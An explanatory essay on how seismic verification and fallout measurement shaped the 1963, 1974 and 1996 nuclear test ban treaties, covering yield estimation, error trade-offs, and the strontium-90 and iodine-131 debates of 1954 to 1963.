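# How measurement shaped limits on nuclear testing, and what that implies for limits on AI

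## What a limit on nuclear testing has to measure

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device to find out how it behaves. The United States carried out the first in July 1945, followed by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. From 1954, governments argued over whether to restrict testing and how to verify compliance. They concluded three main treaties, in 1963, 1974 and 1996, the last of which has still not entered into force. Even so, North Korea is the only state to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026). That restraint now looks less secure. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon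 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both deny. Whether outsiders can check such an accusation depends on what an explosion gives off and how well instruments detect it.

### Why states test, and what yield is

Designers test to learn whether a device works and how large an explosion it makes. Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called testing "a process intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems" (quoted in Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* [comprehensive test ban treaty], 1996). Governments also say they test to check that weapons in the stockpile still work, to make them safer, and to keep laboratory staff expert. All of these reasons are open to dispute, and *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988),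 a report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, sets out the disputes. For example, more conservative designs might need fewer tests, and it is unclear whether governments that trust their own weapons less are more or less likely to end up in a nuclear war.

Many of these arguments centre on yield, the energy that an explosion releases, which is measured in kilotons. A kiloton was first defined as the energy of a thousand tons of the chemical explosive TNT, but this was imprecise because most values for TNT's energy ranged from 900 to 1,100 calories per gram and a ton can be short, metric or long. Scientists in the wartime Manhattan Project therefore fixed the kiloton at 10<sup>12</sup> calories, the energy of a thousand metric tons of TNT at 1,000 calories per gram. Soviet scientists used the same figure. Yield is still somewhat imprecise, because it includes only energy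 available promptly and no one has settled exactly what "promptly" means.

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 13 kilotons. BRAVO, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954, reached 15,000 kilotons, over twice what its designers had expected.

### What an explosion releases

A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium, and most of the fragments, called fission products, are radioactive. Some decay within hours or days, others over decades. Hydrogen bombs also produce them, because a fission explosion sets off the fusion. When a device explodes in the air or near the ground, the fireball lifts the fission products, which condense into particles or settle on dust. Heavier particles come down within hours, near the site and downwind of it. The finest can reach the upper atmosphere, drift around the world and come down over months or years. All of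 this debris is called fallout.

The amount of fallout that reaches people depends on the explosion's yield and height, the share of its energy that comes from fission, and the direction of the wind. Debris from the BRAVO test covered a larger area than its planners had expected and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose crew of twenty-three developed radiation sickness. If an explosion is deep enough underground, the rock traps its debris, though the ground still shakes. The United States first contained a test this way in 1957.

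An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. It vaporises the rock near the device, opens a cavity and sends out a shock wave that crushes the rock it passes through. Once the shock has weakened enough that the rock squeezes and springs back, it travels on as seismic waves of the same kinds that earthquakes make. P-waves (P for primary) pass through the body of the Earth, pushing and pulling the rock along their line of travel as sound does to air, and they reach a distant station first. Surface waves travel along the Earth's outer layers, arrive later and usually move the ground more.

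### Two kinds of evidence, three treaties

Governments got two kinds of evidence from debris and ground waves. Harm evidence consists of measurements that bear on whether an activity hurts people, and how badly. For nuclear testing, these were mainly measurements of fallout. Compliance evidence shows whether a party is keeping to an agreed limit, and for underground tests it came mainly from seismic waves.

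A limit may need evidence of both harm and compliance. Evidence of harm gives a government a reason to stop tests that it finds useful, though it may also have reasons that instruments can't measure directly, such as slowing an adversary's weapons programme. Without evidence of compliance, it would be giving up its own tests without knowing whether the other side had done the same. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, each country usually starts from the cautious working assumption that the others would cheat if they were confident enough of going undetected.

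The three treaties draw their lines in different places:

- The Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.
- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) forbids the United States and the Soviet Union to test weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian.

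Under the debris clause of 1963, radioactivity that drifts over a border is evidence both that people were exposed and that a test took place. The two superpowers later accused each other of letting radioactivity from underground tests leak across borders. The Office of Technology Assessment classed such a leak as a technical violation if the treaty is viewed as an arms control measure, and as a material violation if it is viewed as protecting the environment.

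None of the three treaties limits the weapons themselves. They limit the place or size of an explosion, which is a proxy measure, a quantity that governments can measure and that stands in for the one they care about. For many advocates of a ban, that was the development of new weapons. The proxy worked imperfectly. In the three decades after 1963, six states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week by the count of Richards and Zavales. By 1988 the first two treaties had ended atmospheric testing by the states that kept to them, but had not stopped the development of new warheads.

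Where a limit is set also determines what monitors have to look for. Satellites can detect the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere, and sound travels so well through water that underwater sensors cover the oceans. Underground tests are harder to monitor, and the main tool for detecting them is seismology, the study of earthquakes.

### From ground motion to kilotons

A seismometer is in essence a heavy weight on a spring, inside a frame fixed to the ground. When a wave passes, the frame moves and the weight lags behind. The instrument records the difference, which can be as small as the spacing between atoms. Seismologists turn such recordings into a seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of an event's ground waves. For P-waves the formula is

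m = log (A/T) + B

where A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the time that one cycle of the wave takes, in seconds, and B corrects for distance, because waves weaken as they travel. The logarithm is to base 10, so one unit of magnitude means ten times the wave amplitude. Surface waves have a magnitude scale of their own.

The step from magnitude to yield takes a second formula, with the general form

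m = a + b log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b sets how fast magnitude climbs as yield grows. Seismologists find both by plotting explosions whose yields they already know. Turned around to give the yield, the formula reads Y = 10<sup>(m − a)/b</sup>, and small changes in a or b then have large effects.

With a = 3.9 and b = 2/3, the values that apparently lay behind American estimates in 1959, an event of magnitude 4.75 gives an exponent of 0.85 ÷ 0.667, or 1.275, and a yield of about 19 kilotons. A 1981 study of the Nevada test site reported almost the same a, 3.92, but a higher b, 0.81, which lowers the exponent to 1.02 and the yield to between 10 and 11 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, Richards and Zavales cite a = 4.45 and b = 0.75, which give an exponent of 0.4 and a yield of 2.5 kilotons. The same magnitude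 can therefore correspond to explosions that differ more than sevenfold in yield.

Because magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, an error of 0.3 in the magnitude, or in a, multiplies or divides the estimated yield by 10<sup>0.4</sup>, about 2.5, when b is 0.75. Errors of that size are common in P-wave magnitudes from single stations, which typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4. Correcting for the conditions at each station reduces this to between 0.1 and 0.15. Averaging over many stations reduces the scatter further, but it does not correct a wrong value of a, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. This kind of error, known as magnitude bias, occurs when rock carries waves better at one site than at another, and its size was the subject of a long dispute over Soviet tests.

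### Three tasks and two kinds of mistake

Before anyone can estimate a yield, a monitoring network has to detect the event and analysts have to identify it as an explosion. A network can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

Detection means noticing an event and locating it. Locating it involves four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin), so analysts need at least four measurements, usually P-wave arrival times at four stations. Modern instruments are sensitive enough, but background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic can hide the signal. In July 1985 a group of seismometers in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at a Soviet site 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about thirty times the noise level. Seismologists describe a network by its detection threshold, the smallest event it detects with a stated confidence, commonly a 90 per cent chance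 that at least four stations record it.

Identification means telling an explosion from an earthquake, or from anything else that shakes the ground. About 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year. Analysts can rule out many of them by location and depth, since many earthquakes start far below 2.5 kilometres, the approximate depth of the deepest nuclear explosion as of 1988. For shallow events, analysts rely on a physical difference. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, which puts more energy into surface waves for the same strength of P-wave. Quarry blasts are harder to rule out because chemical explosions push outward too. As a rough rule, the Office of Technology Assessment put the threshold for identification half a magnitude unit above the one for detection. At b = 0.75, this means an explosion must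 have between four and five times the yield to be identified as it needs to be detected.

Estimating an explosion's yield, or size, matters most under a limit like the one set in 1974, because a complete ban prohibits nuclear explosions of any size.

Monitors can miss a violation because they don't detect a forbidden test, mistake it for an earthquake or judge it to be under the limit. They can also raise a false alarm by mistaking a natural or lawful event for a violation. More and better stations reduce both kinds of error. With a given network, though, a government that is quicker to call events suspicious will catch more cheating and make more wrong accusations.

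Suppose the limit is 150 kilotons and yield estimates have a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. If a state tests twenty devices at exactly 150 kilotons, it complies with the limit, but the Office of Technology Assessment calculated a 92 per cent chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in forty of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and the chance that two such tests would both be measured that low is about one in 1,600.

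Police allow for the same problem when they ignore a car doing 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone and stop one doing over 65. The Office reckoned that, by that standard, an estimate would have to reach 180 or 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely. If the uncertainty is a factor of two and an accusation requires an estimate above 190 kilotons, the estimate for a lawful 150-kiloton test will still be above that line about one time in four, and the estimate for a forbidden 200-kiloton test will be below it more than four times in ten.

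Identification involves the same trade-off. Around 180 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more struck Soviet land each year, so a network that identified 90 per cent of them would leave some eighteen a year unexplained, each a possible false alarm. A state planning a secret test of that size would still face a 90 per cent chance of having it identified.

### Who decides what is adequate

Statisticians can work out these error rates for any proposed network. Technical experts have often also had to decide whether the rates are good enough, which Richards and Zavales call "ultimately a political question". They trace the recurring trouble in test ban debates to the point where an assessment of what instruments can do becomes a judgment about whether their performance is acceptable. Even the 95 per cent confidence level used to state a factor of two uncertainty is a convention of the field.

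The Office of Technology Assessment compared verifying a treaty to keeping two countries on their own banks of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to deter them from crossing depends on how deep the water is and whether the far bank holds anything worth having. The thinness of the ice stands for the quality of monitoring, the depth of the water for the consequences of being caught, and the value of what is on the far bank for the military gain from cheating. Two people who agree on every seismic measurement can still disagree about those consequences and gains, and so about whether a treaty is verifiable.

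How precise the measurement must be also depends on the size of the limit. A factor-of-two uncertainty spans 50 to 200 kilotons around a yield of 100 kilotons, but only half a kiloton to two kilotons around a yield of one, which may matter much less to a military planner. Under a complete ban, some yields will always be too small for seismic monitoring to detect with confidence. The Office thought governments could still reasonably call such a ban adequately verified if its advantages outweighed whatever a cheating country might gain from tests that small.

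The danger is that a government may judge monitoring adequate or inadequate according to whether it wants the treaty. The Office found that past decisions about adequacy in the United States had followed how desirable the treaty seemed and how politically attractive a particular monitoring system was.

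## 1954 to 1963: Measuring fallout and arguing over its harm

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the BRAVO hydrogen bomb on a coral island at Bikini Atoll. The high-altitude winds shifted unexpectedly, and the debris missed the rafts that the planners had put out to measure it and fell on inhabited islands to the east. Sixty-four Marshall Islanders received about 175 roentgens of radiation, according to *Health Aspects of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Dunning, 1964), a pamphlet for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American nuclear weapons. The Commission thought that 500 roentgens over a day and a half would endanger the lives of about half the people who received it. Fifty-eight of the islanders had skin lesions and thirty-five lost hair. The crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* may have received more radiation. One of the fishermen died that September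 of what Dunning recorded as a liver disorder complicated by jaundice and pneumonia.

After BRAVO, nobody could seriously dispute that heavy fallout close to a test injures people. Over the next nine years, people argued about the harm from much lighter fallout that spread over the whole world.

### One chest X-ray

Almost a year after BRAVO, the Commission published its account of the test in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1955), which opened with a statement from the chairman, Lewis Strauss. The report put the contaminated area at about 7,000 square miles, in a cigar shape some 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. In a belt reaching 140 miles downwind, the radiation would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone who stayed outdoors for 36 hours. The Commission had readings from twenty-five points on five atolls and calculated the rest of the map.

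Strauss was frank about what such a bomb would do in a war and much more reassuring about tests. The average American had so far received about a tenth of a roentgen from all countries' tests, which Strauss compared to one chest X-ray. The Commission called its strontium measurements "reassuring" and estimated that the amount in the soil would have to increase many thousand times before anyone noticed an effect. It likened the remaining risk to that of making explosives or moving petrol by road, and weighed it against the security of the "free world". It also argued that fallout was a reason to test, because without full-size explosions Americans would not have known how far the debris could travel and would have been more vulnerable to an enemy's bombs.

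Critics thought this account was slanted, partly because the Commission was judging the safety of its own programme. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997), an article from a research institute critical of the nuclear weapons establishment, accuses the Commission of consistently denying that the public was in danger. The X-ray comparison also had weaknesses that readers could find without secret data. A chest X-ray is aimed at the chest, while debris on the ground irradiates the whole body, including the reproductive organs, where genetic damage happens. An average hides places with heavy fallout, and a dose per person doesn't show how many people received it.

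A small dose per person could still add many mutant genes across a whole population. Six geneticists on a National Academy of Sciences committee had estimated that a dose equal to thirty years of natural radiation would add about one mutant gene to the next generation for every fifty people. By 1955, Americans had received about a fiftieth of that dose from fallout, the same exposure Strauss had compared to a chest X-ray. For a population of 165 million, that implies about 66,000 mutant genes, though the geneticists thought their rule could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

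### Following strontium from the sky to the bone

A nuclear explosion creates about 200 radioactive substances. Most decay quickly or do not enter the body easily, and Dunning needed only five to estimate the internal dose. Strontium-90 worried scientists most in the 1950s. It takes 28 years to lose half its radioactivity, and it is chemically similar to calcium, so plants take it up from the soil, cows pass some of it into milk, and people store it in their bones. There it irradiates the bone and marrow and can cause bone cancer or leukemia.

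Project Sunshine, the Commission's worldwide survey of strontium-90, marked a change in what the Commission looked for. Jessee (2013), in *Radiation Ecologies*, a history of fallout research, argues that the Commission's safety staff had brought their methods from the wartime plutonium factories. They protected people from radiation outside the body and assumed that debris would stay within the test site or disperse harmlessly in the air. Hydrogen bombs made that assumption untenable by sending far more debris into the upper atmosphere, and ecologists, oceanographers and meteorologists began to trace radioactivity through food chains, seas and winds.

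The surveys started with simple equipment. Stations across North America put out sheets of gummed film to catch falling dust. Atomic Energy Commission staff collected fallout in high-walled steel pots in New York and in galvanised tubs in Pittsburgh. The Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958) charts the strontium collected in these pots and tubs from 1954 to 1957. Other teams analysed soil, plants, milk and bone.

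American and British government scientists measured about 600 bone samples from autopsies in many countries in late 1955 and early 1956. *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Federation of American Scientists, 1957) reported that, on average, strontium from fallout gave the bones about 1/400 of the dose they received from natural radiation. The figure was about three times as high for children in the northern hemisphere, because growing bones take up more calcium and more strontium with it. The highest reading, a fifth of the natural dose, came from a person in Vancouver, where other people's samples were ordinary.

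Soil and diet explained part of this spread. Where soil holds little calcium, as in parts of Wales, plants take up more strontium, and people living entirely on local food could build up forty times the average amount. Plant food has about seven times as much strontium per unit of calcium as milk, so people who get their calcium from vegetables accumulate more. Rain also contributed, because a storm that met a fresh cloud of debris could bring down a hundred times the usual fallout over a large area.

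The Federation also used the surveys to make forecasts, which it warned were very rough. Even if all tests stopped, the dose from strontium in bones would keep rising until about 1970, to roughly a tenth of the natural dose, because so much debris was still in the stratosphere. If tests continued at the current rate of about ten million tons of fission energy a year, it would reach about half the natural dose by 2000.

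### Who held the data

The Commission ran the tests, controlled what the public could learn about the bombs, and operated the largest monitoring network. It shared its data selectively. According to Ortmeyer and Makhijani, after fallout fogged film and Kodak threatened to sue, the Commission gave photographic manufacturers maps and forecasts of contamination so that they could buy clean materials, but it gave dairies and milk drinkers nothing comparable.

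Independent scientists could measure radioactivity locally. In April 1953 students in a radiochemistry class in upstate New York noticed their Geiger counters reading up to 1,000 times normal after a rainstorm, and found contamination on roofs, puddles and leaves around the town. The rain had brought down debris from a test held in Nevada two days earlier. One of their teachers published the finding in *Science*. Independent scientists were much less able to measure fallout worldwide, and the Federation's committee took its bone figures from the American and British governments' programmes.

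Some of the best-informed scientists also worked for the state. *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate* (Laucht, 2015) examines Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association, which published a statement on strontium hazards in April 1957. Several members were government employees, and the association had committed itself to "objectivity" in political matters without clearly defining the term. Laucht finds that members were caught between acting as neutral experts and as responsible citizens.

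The St. Louis baby tooth survey was the most ambitious attempt to collect data outside government. Physicians there started it in 1958, and dentists, doctors, librarians and school officials told parents about it (Knox, 2025, *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States*). By 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth. Baby teeth were a clever choice because they form around birth and during the first year of life, and their strontium reflects what mother and baby ate then. Once a tooth falls out, a laboratory can measure its strontium without taking anything from a living child or waiting for an autopsy. The scientists found that strontium-90 had risen significantly, most steeply in periods of heavy testing, although St. Louis is more than a thousand miles from the Nevada site.

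Knox, who writes for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, credits such evidence with persuading leaders to sign the 1963 treaty. The timing limits how much the teeth themselves could have contributed. Children usually lose their first teeth at six or seven, so a tooth shed in 1963 came from a child born around 1956. The teeth that formed during the heaviest fallout, in 1962 and 1963, did not come out until the end of the decade. The survey also measured a dose, which is not enough on its own to work out how many children will fall ill.

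### Iodine in milk

The surveys focused much less on iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. The Commission thought this short life limited the danger. In 1955 it estimated that the previous spring's tests had given Americans only a few per cent of the yearly dose a person could receive indefinitely without noticeable effects.

A cow grazes over a large area every day, and its milk can reach a child within days. The thyroid, a small gland in the neck, concentrates iodine. Children have smaller thyroids and drink more milk, so they receive a much higher dose than adults from the same contamination.

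Researchers had early evidence that iodine-131 could reach people through milk. In 1953, scientists at the Hanford nuclear site fed iodine-131 to sheep, measured it in their milk, and inferred that it would appear in dairy products. At a 1955 United Nations conference, one group argued that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was ten thousand times too high for grazing animals, and that a similar cut was needed to protect people who drank their milk.

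Monitoring in the places most at risk was poor. In 1953, the Public Health Service tested milk in St. George, Utah, near the Nevada test site, by taking a carton from a shop, though most families in the area drank milk from their own cows. One of the monitors later recalled that they had treated milk samples with an acid that removed all the iodine. In 1957, after a fire at the Windscale nuclear plant in Britain, officials ordered farmers to dump the milk from 200 square miles. The fire had released at most 27,000 curies of iodine-131. Atmospheric tests in the 1950s released about 150 million curies, but the US government never ordered anyone to dump milk.

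### Is there a safe dose?

Scientists could estimate radiation doses from measurements of strontium or iodine. To estimate the number of deaths from those doses, they also had to know the effects of small amounts of radiation, which they could not observe directly. They worked with two rival assumptions. One was that harm is proportional to dose, so half the dose causes half the cases and even the smallest dose causes some. The other was that doses below a certain threshold cause no harm.

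Nearly all geneticists accepted that genetic damage was proportional to the radiation dose. They believed that mutations add up over a person's reproductive years, however slowly the radiation arrives, and that almost all mutations are harmful. The size of the effect was much less certain. Studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had given no definite answer, and estimates of the dose that would double the natural mutation rate varied widely.

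Cancer was more contentious. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis reported in *Science* that leukemia was roughly proportional to radiation dose, both in patients who had received X-ray treatment for a spinal disease and in survivors of the two atomic bombings. A dose equal to a lifetime of natural radiation produced one or two extra cases a year per 100,000 people, against a normal rate of about seven. On that basis, natural radiation would cause 10 to 20 per cent of all leukemia. The higher rates among radiologists, and among patients given X-rays for an enlarged thymus gland, also fitted this pattern.

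Lewis's patients and survivors had received far larger doses than fallout would ever give most people, so applying the result to fallout meant extending the line well below the data. Scientists who believed in a threshold could point to the thin human evidence on bone cancer, which the Federation summarised. Decades earlier, doctors had treated patients with radium. Of 36 patients who had absorbed at least 100 times the natural bone dose, 32 had visible bone damage, but only a few had cancer. The dose was reliably known for just one of the cancer patients, and it was about 1,000 times the natural level. Three other patients had received three or four times that dose without developing cancer. Animal experiments, however, made it probable, though not certain, that even very small doses cause some cancers.

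### How the same data supported both sides

Suppose that fallout gives each of 3 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960, a dose of 1 millisievert. (The sievert is the modern unit of dose, weighted for biological harm. One millisievert is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year.) Suppose also that harm is proportional to dose, with a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, about the value that radiation protection bodies use today. Each person's added risk is then 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Across 3 billion people, that is 150,000 deaths.

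Both results are correct. A government that wants to test can quote the risk of 1 in 20,000, which is much smaller than risks people accept every day, and an opponent can quote the 150,000 deaths. A health survey could not settle whether those deaths occur. If one person in five dies of cancer anyway, 600 million of those 3 billion people will, and the extra deaths raise that total by 0.025 per cent. If there is a threshold and the total dose stays below it, there are no extra deaths, and a survey would look much the same.

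The Federation's committee made this its main theme in 1957, listing pairs of opposite conclusions and calling both correct. If tests continued, strontium would give the average person's bones about as much radiation as the walls of a brick house do, or one two-thousandth of the smallest dose known to have accompanied a bone cancer. Yet if cancer is proportional to dose, the tests up to 1956 alone would cause leukemia or bone cancer in 60,000 people. For genetic harm, continued testing would expose people to no more extra radiation than moving to a place 1,000 feet higher, while the weapons already exploded would eventually cause at least thousands of deaths, and more likely tens of thousands.

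The committee thought experts disagreed little about the doses. Someone who believed tests protected the country would tend to call the hazard "negligible", while someone who saw a test ban as a first step towards easing international tension would tend to call it "alarming". The committee concluded that fallout deserved moderate weight and that governments should decide about testing mainly on other grounds.

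It did make one argument that did not depend on the size of the risk. A doctor who orders an X-ray judges that the patient will benefit. People outside the testing countries had not agreed to be exposed, and it was far from obvious that they would see another country's weapons as compensation. For this reason the committee avoided the term "permissible dose", which could mean either a harmless dose or one whose harm the exposed people had accepted.

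Officials could also exploit ambiguity in the word "fallout". The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament in 1957 that Britain's coming tests would be high air bursts without heavy fallout. The Federation pointed out that this was true only near the site, because exploding a bomb high up increases the fallout that spreads around the world.

### Pauling against Teller

The chemist Linus Pauling did more than anyone to put the large totals before the public. In the spring of 1957 he wrote to thousands of American scientists asking them to call for an end to tests, and more than 2,000 agreed within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine. President Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling took an international version to the United Nations with 9,235 signatures, a number that later passed 11,000.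 The petition, which the Davidson Institute reproduces in part, begins with damage to health and to "the pool of human germ plasm". It then argues that an agreement to control the weapons was feasible while only three powers had them, an argument that did not depend on fallout being harmful.

Pauling's numbers were large because they covered the whole world and many generations. In November 1958, in remarks posted on a Suffolk University website as *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958*, he estimated that one large test would sacrifice 15,000 unborn children, and that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living. For some of his material, according to Gramling (2015), in *Nuclear Fallout*, Pauling cited a 1958 speech on carbon-14 by Willard Libby, a prominent advocate of testing. Carbon-14 forms when neutrons from a bomb strike nitrogen in the air. It gives each person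 a tiny dose but lasts for thousands of years, so adding up the harm over all future generations gives a much larger total than stopping at thirty years.

The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, made a similar calculation. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958), he estimated that each megaton (a million tons of TNT) exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people through cancer, genetic disorders and other illness. Dunning later counted 511 megatons in all atmospheric tests up to 1963. At Sakharov's rate, those tests would eventually harm about five million people, nearly all of them too scattered in time and place for anyone to identify.

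Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the American hydrogen bomb, argued the opposite case. He and the physicist Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of smoking one cigarette every two months. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* recounts a televised debate in which Teller argued that the dangers were unproven and would in any case be small beside those of a nuclear war, which he said testing helped to deter. Pauling called Teller and Latter's article in *Life* magazine "an apology for evil".

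Better measurements of strontium could not have ended this dispute. Teller's cigarette comparison described the risk to one person, while Pauling's estimate of 15,000 children described the total harm. They also disagreed about the effects of small doses, but Teller's second argument, that tests prevented war, would have justified testing even on Pauling's estimate if one accepted it.

### The United Nations counts the cases

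The United Nations set up a scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, which delivered its first report in 1958. One of the committee's papers, *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), explains how to estimate how many people a bomb's fallout would harm. The UN secretariat wrote it with a group of the committee's experts, who listed sixteen steps between the release of strontium-90 into the stratosphere and the average dose to human marrow.

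The calculation starts by treating the stratosphere as a leaking tank:

F = kQ

where Q is the amount of strontium still aloft, F the amount that falls each year, and k the share of the stock that comes down annually. The experts took k to be 0.1, though published estimates ran from 0.07 to 0.2. The deposit on the ground, D, then changes according to

dD/dt = F − 0.025 D

because about 2.5 per cent of the strontium decays each year. They doubled the global average, since most people live at latitudes where more debris falls. From there they estimated how much strontium would pass into food, from food into bone, and from bone to marrow, and each of those steps brought in another uncertain number.

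Assuming that harm is proportional to dose, another year of testing at recent rates would eventually cause 365 to 820 cases of leukemia if the whole world got its calcium from milk, and about six times as many, 2,190 to 4,920, if it lived on rice. On the same assumption, a year of natural radiation would cause 6,800 cases. If radiation caused leukemia only above a threshold dose, the tests would cause far fewer cases. The range for major genetic defects was much wider, from 1,140 to 45,600 for one assumed rate of testing. The experts stressed that these figures were possibilities that nobody could rule out, not predictions or even likely outcomes.

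The committee had no time to review the paper but released it for scientists to use. The committee's main report included estimates of cases per year but not the total numbers of cases.

American diplomats had seen a draft in May. The State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a secret cable from the US mission to the United Nations, lists the draft's most worrying figures. On the worst assumptions, continued tests would cause between 2,000 and 30,000 leukemias a year, up to 170,000 bone tumours and up to 120,000 major genetic defects. The members had also been negotiating over a sentence in the conclusions saying that ending radioactive contamination from explosions would benefit human health. Washington considered a Belgian version the best wording it could get, but the mission expected people to read even that as a call to suspend tests.

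In Congress, too, people drew opposite conclusions from the same testimony. Charles Dunham, a senior Commission official, presented fallout figures to a subcommittee in May 1959 and saw "no cause for alarm". The subcommittee's chairman, Chet Holifield, thought the figures justified its concern. Papers Past's *Effect of Fallout*, a press report from that week, reports that the Commission's new chairman, John McCone, conceded that unrestricted testing in future could create "a very serious hazard" but maintained that past tests had not. By then, the Commission accepted that some level of testing was too dangerous to allow, but people still disagreed about how close the world had come to it.

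### The fallout of 1961 and 1962

The testing powers paused in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series that included a 58-megaton explosion, the largest ever. The United States returned to atmospheric tests in 1962. By Jessee's account, people around the world were exposed to as much fallout that year as from all earlier tests. Dunning counted 511 megatons up to 1963, of which about 70 per cent came from Soviet tests and 193 megatons came from fission.

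During the Soviet series the US Public Health Service announced that fallout levels did "not warrant undue public concern", although it accepted that the tests added to the risk of illness and genetic damage. Time's *The Atom* reported this alongside Teller's view that the danger was "grossly and improperly exaggerated". Pauling telegraphed President Kennedy that a repeat of the 1961 Soviet tests would seriously damage more than 20 million unborn children, a total that included stillbirths, embryonic deaths and the effects of carbon-14. The blog Atomic Insights reprints the telegram in *Linus Pauling Letter to President Kennedy about nuclear weapons testing*.

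The Federal Radiation Council's *Health Implications of Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Testing Through 1961* attributed much of the apparent disagreement among scientists to presentation, as the Federation had done five years earlier. Some scientists gave the tiny risk to an individual, and others gave the total number of people affected. The Council, which Eisenhower had set up in 1959 to advise on radiation standards, regarded its estimates as upper limits. In the hearings *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, Congress heard evidence that radiation spread out over time seemed to cause only a quarter, or perhaps a sixth, as many gene mutations as the same dose received quickly. Because fallout delivers its dose slowly, this evidence weakened the highest genetic estimates, which were based on the assumption that the rate made no difference.

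When iodine-131 in Utah's milk exceeded the Council's guideline, state officials in Utah and Minnesota diverted contaminated milk from the market. In September 1962 the Council, whose members included the Commission's chairman and the secretary of defense, announced that its guidelines should not apply to fallout without further study. It reasoned that even exposures many times above the guidelines would not cause a detectable increase in disease, and that countermeasures might do more harm than good. In 1969 the Council's chairman defended the decision, saying that diverting milk would have caused malnutrition.

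This argument depended heavily on the word "detectable." As the sum for 3 billion people shows, 150,000 deaths could also be undetectable. Four years earlier, the American diplomats had picked out the same point in the UN draft as a reason for alarm, since radiation might do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could identify the cause.

### Who was nearer the truth

The Commission was about right on the average dose to the whole body. Dunning estimated in 1964 that all past tests would give Americans 0.11 roentgens over thirty years, about 3 per cent of what they would receive from nature and less than the difference in natural dose between one part of the country and another. That is about 1.1 millisieverts, close to the dose in the illustrative sum. At a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, it implies roughly 10,000 deaths among the 190 million Americans then alive,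 or about 1 in 18,000. If harm is proportional to dose, the critics were also right that a very small average dose could mean thousands of deaths.

The forecasts greatly overestimated how long debris would stay in the stratosphere. The UN experts' value for k meant that half of it would take about seven years to come down. By 1964 Dunning put that time at about six months for debris in the lower stratosphere near the poles, and a year or less near the equator. Fallout therefore came down sooner after a test than governments had supposed. About two-thirds of the polar debris fell between 30 and 60 degrees north, where most of the world's people live.

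The official estimates of iodine-131 doses were badly wrong. Harold Knapp, of the Commission's own fallout branch, calculated in 1962 that one test in 1953 might have given children in St. George thyroid doses of 120 to 440 rad. (The rad, like the sievert, is a unit of radiation dose, and one mammogram gives roughly 0.4 rad.) Ortmeyer and Makhijani report that the Commission tried to suppress the study, then released it with a warning to treat its conclusions with considerable reservation. Researchers at one of the Commission's laboratories confirmed the problem in 1966 and found high doses far from the test site: 46 rad for children in Salt Lake City, 56 in Roswell, New Mexico, and 15 in Albany, New York.

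In 1997 the National Cancer Institute released results from a study that Congress had ordered fourteen years earlier. The study reconstructed doses county by county from weather data and records of milk production and consumption. American children had received an average of 6 to 14 rad to the thyroid from the Nevada tests, and 27 to 112 rad in the 24 worst-affected counties. The estimate Congress had heard in 1959, which people still quoted, was 0.2 to 0.4 rad. The Institute expected the exposures to cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers, of which doctors had diagnosed about 30 per cent by then. Since 5 to 10 per cent of thyroid cancers are fatal, that implies 500 to 7,500 deaths.

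Officials' deception of independent scientists only partly explains the error. Ortmeyer and Makhijani trace the low 1959 figure to congressional testimony by Edward Lewis, whose leukemia paper had greatly strengthened the critics' case. The critics had concentrated on strontium and genetic damage, and for years most of them also underestimated the isotope that proved most harmful to American children.

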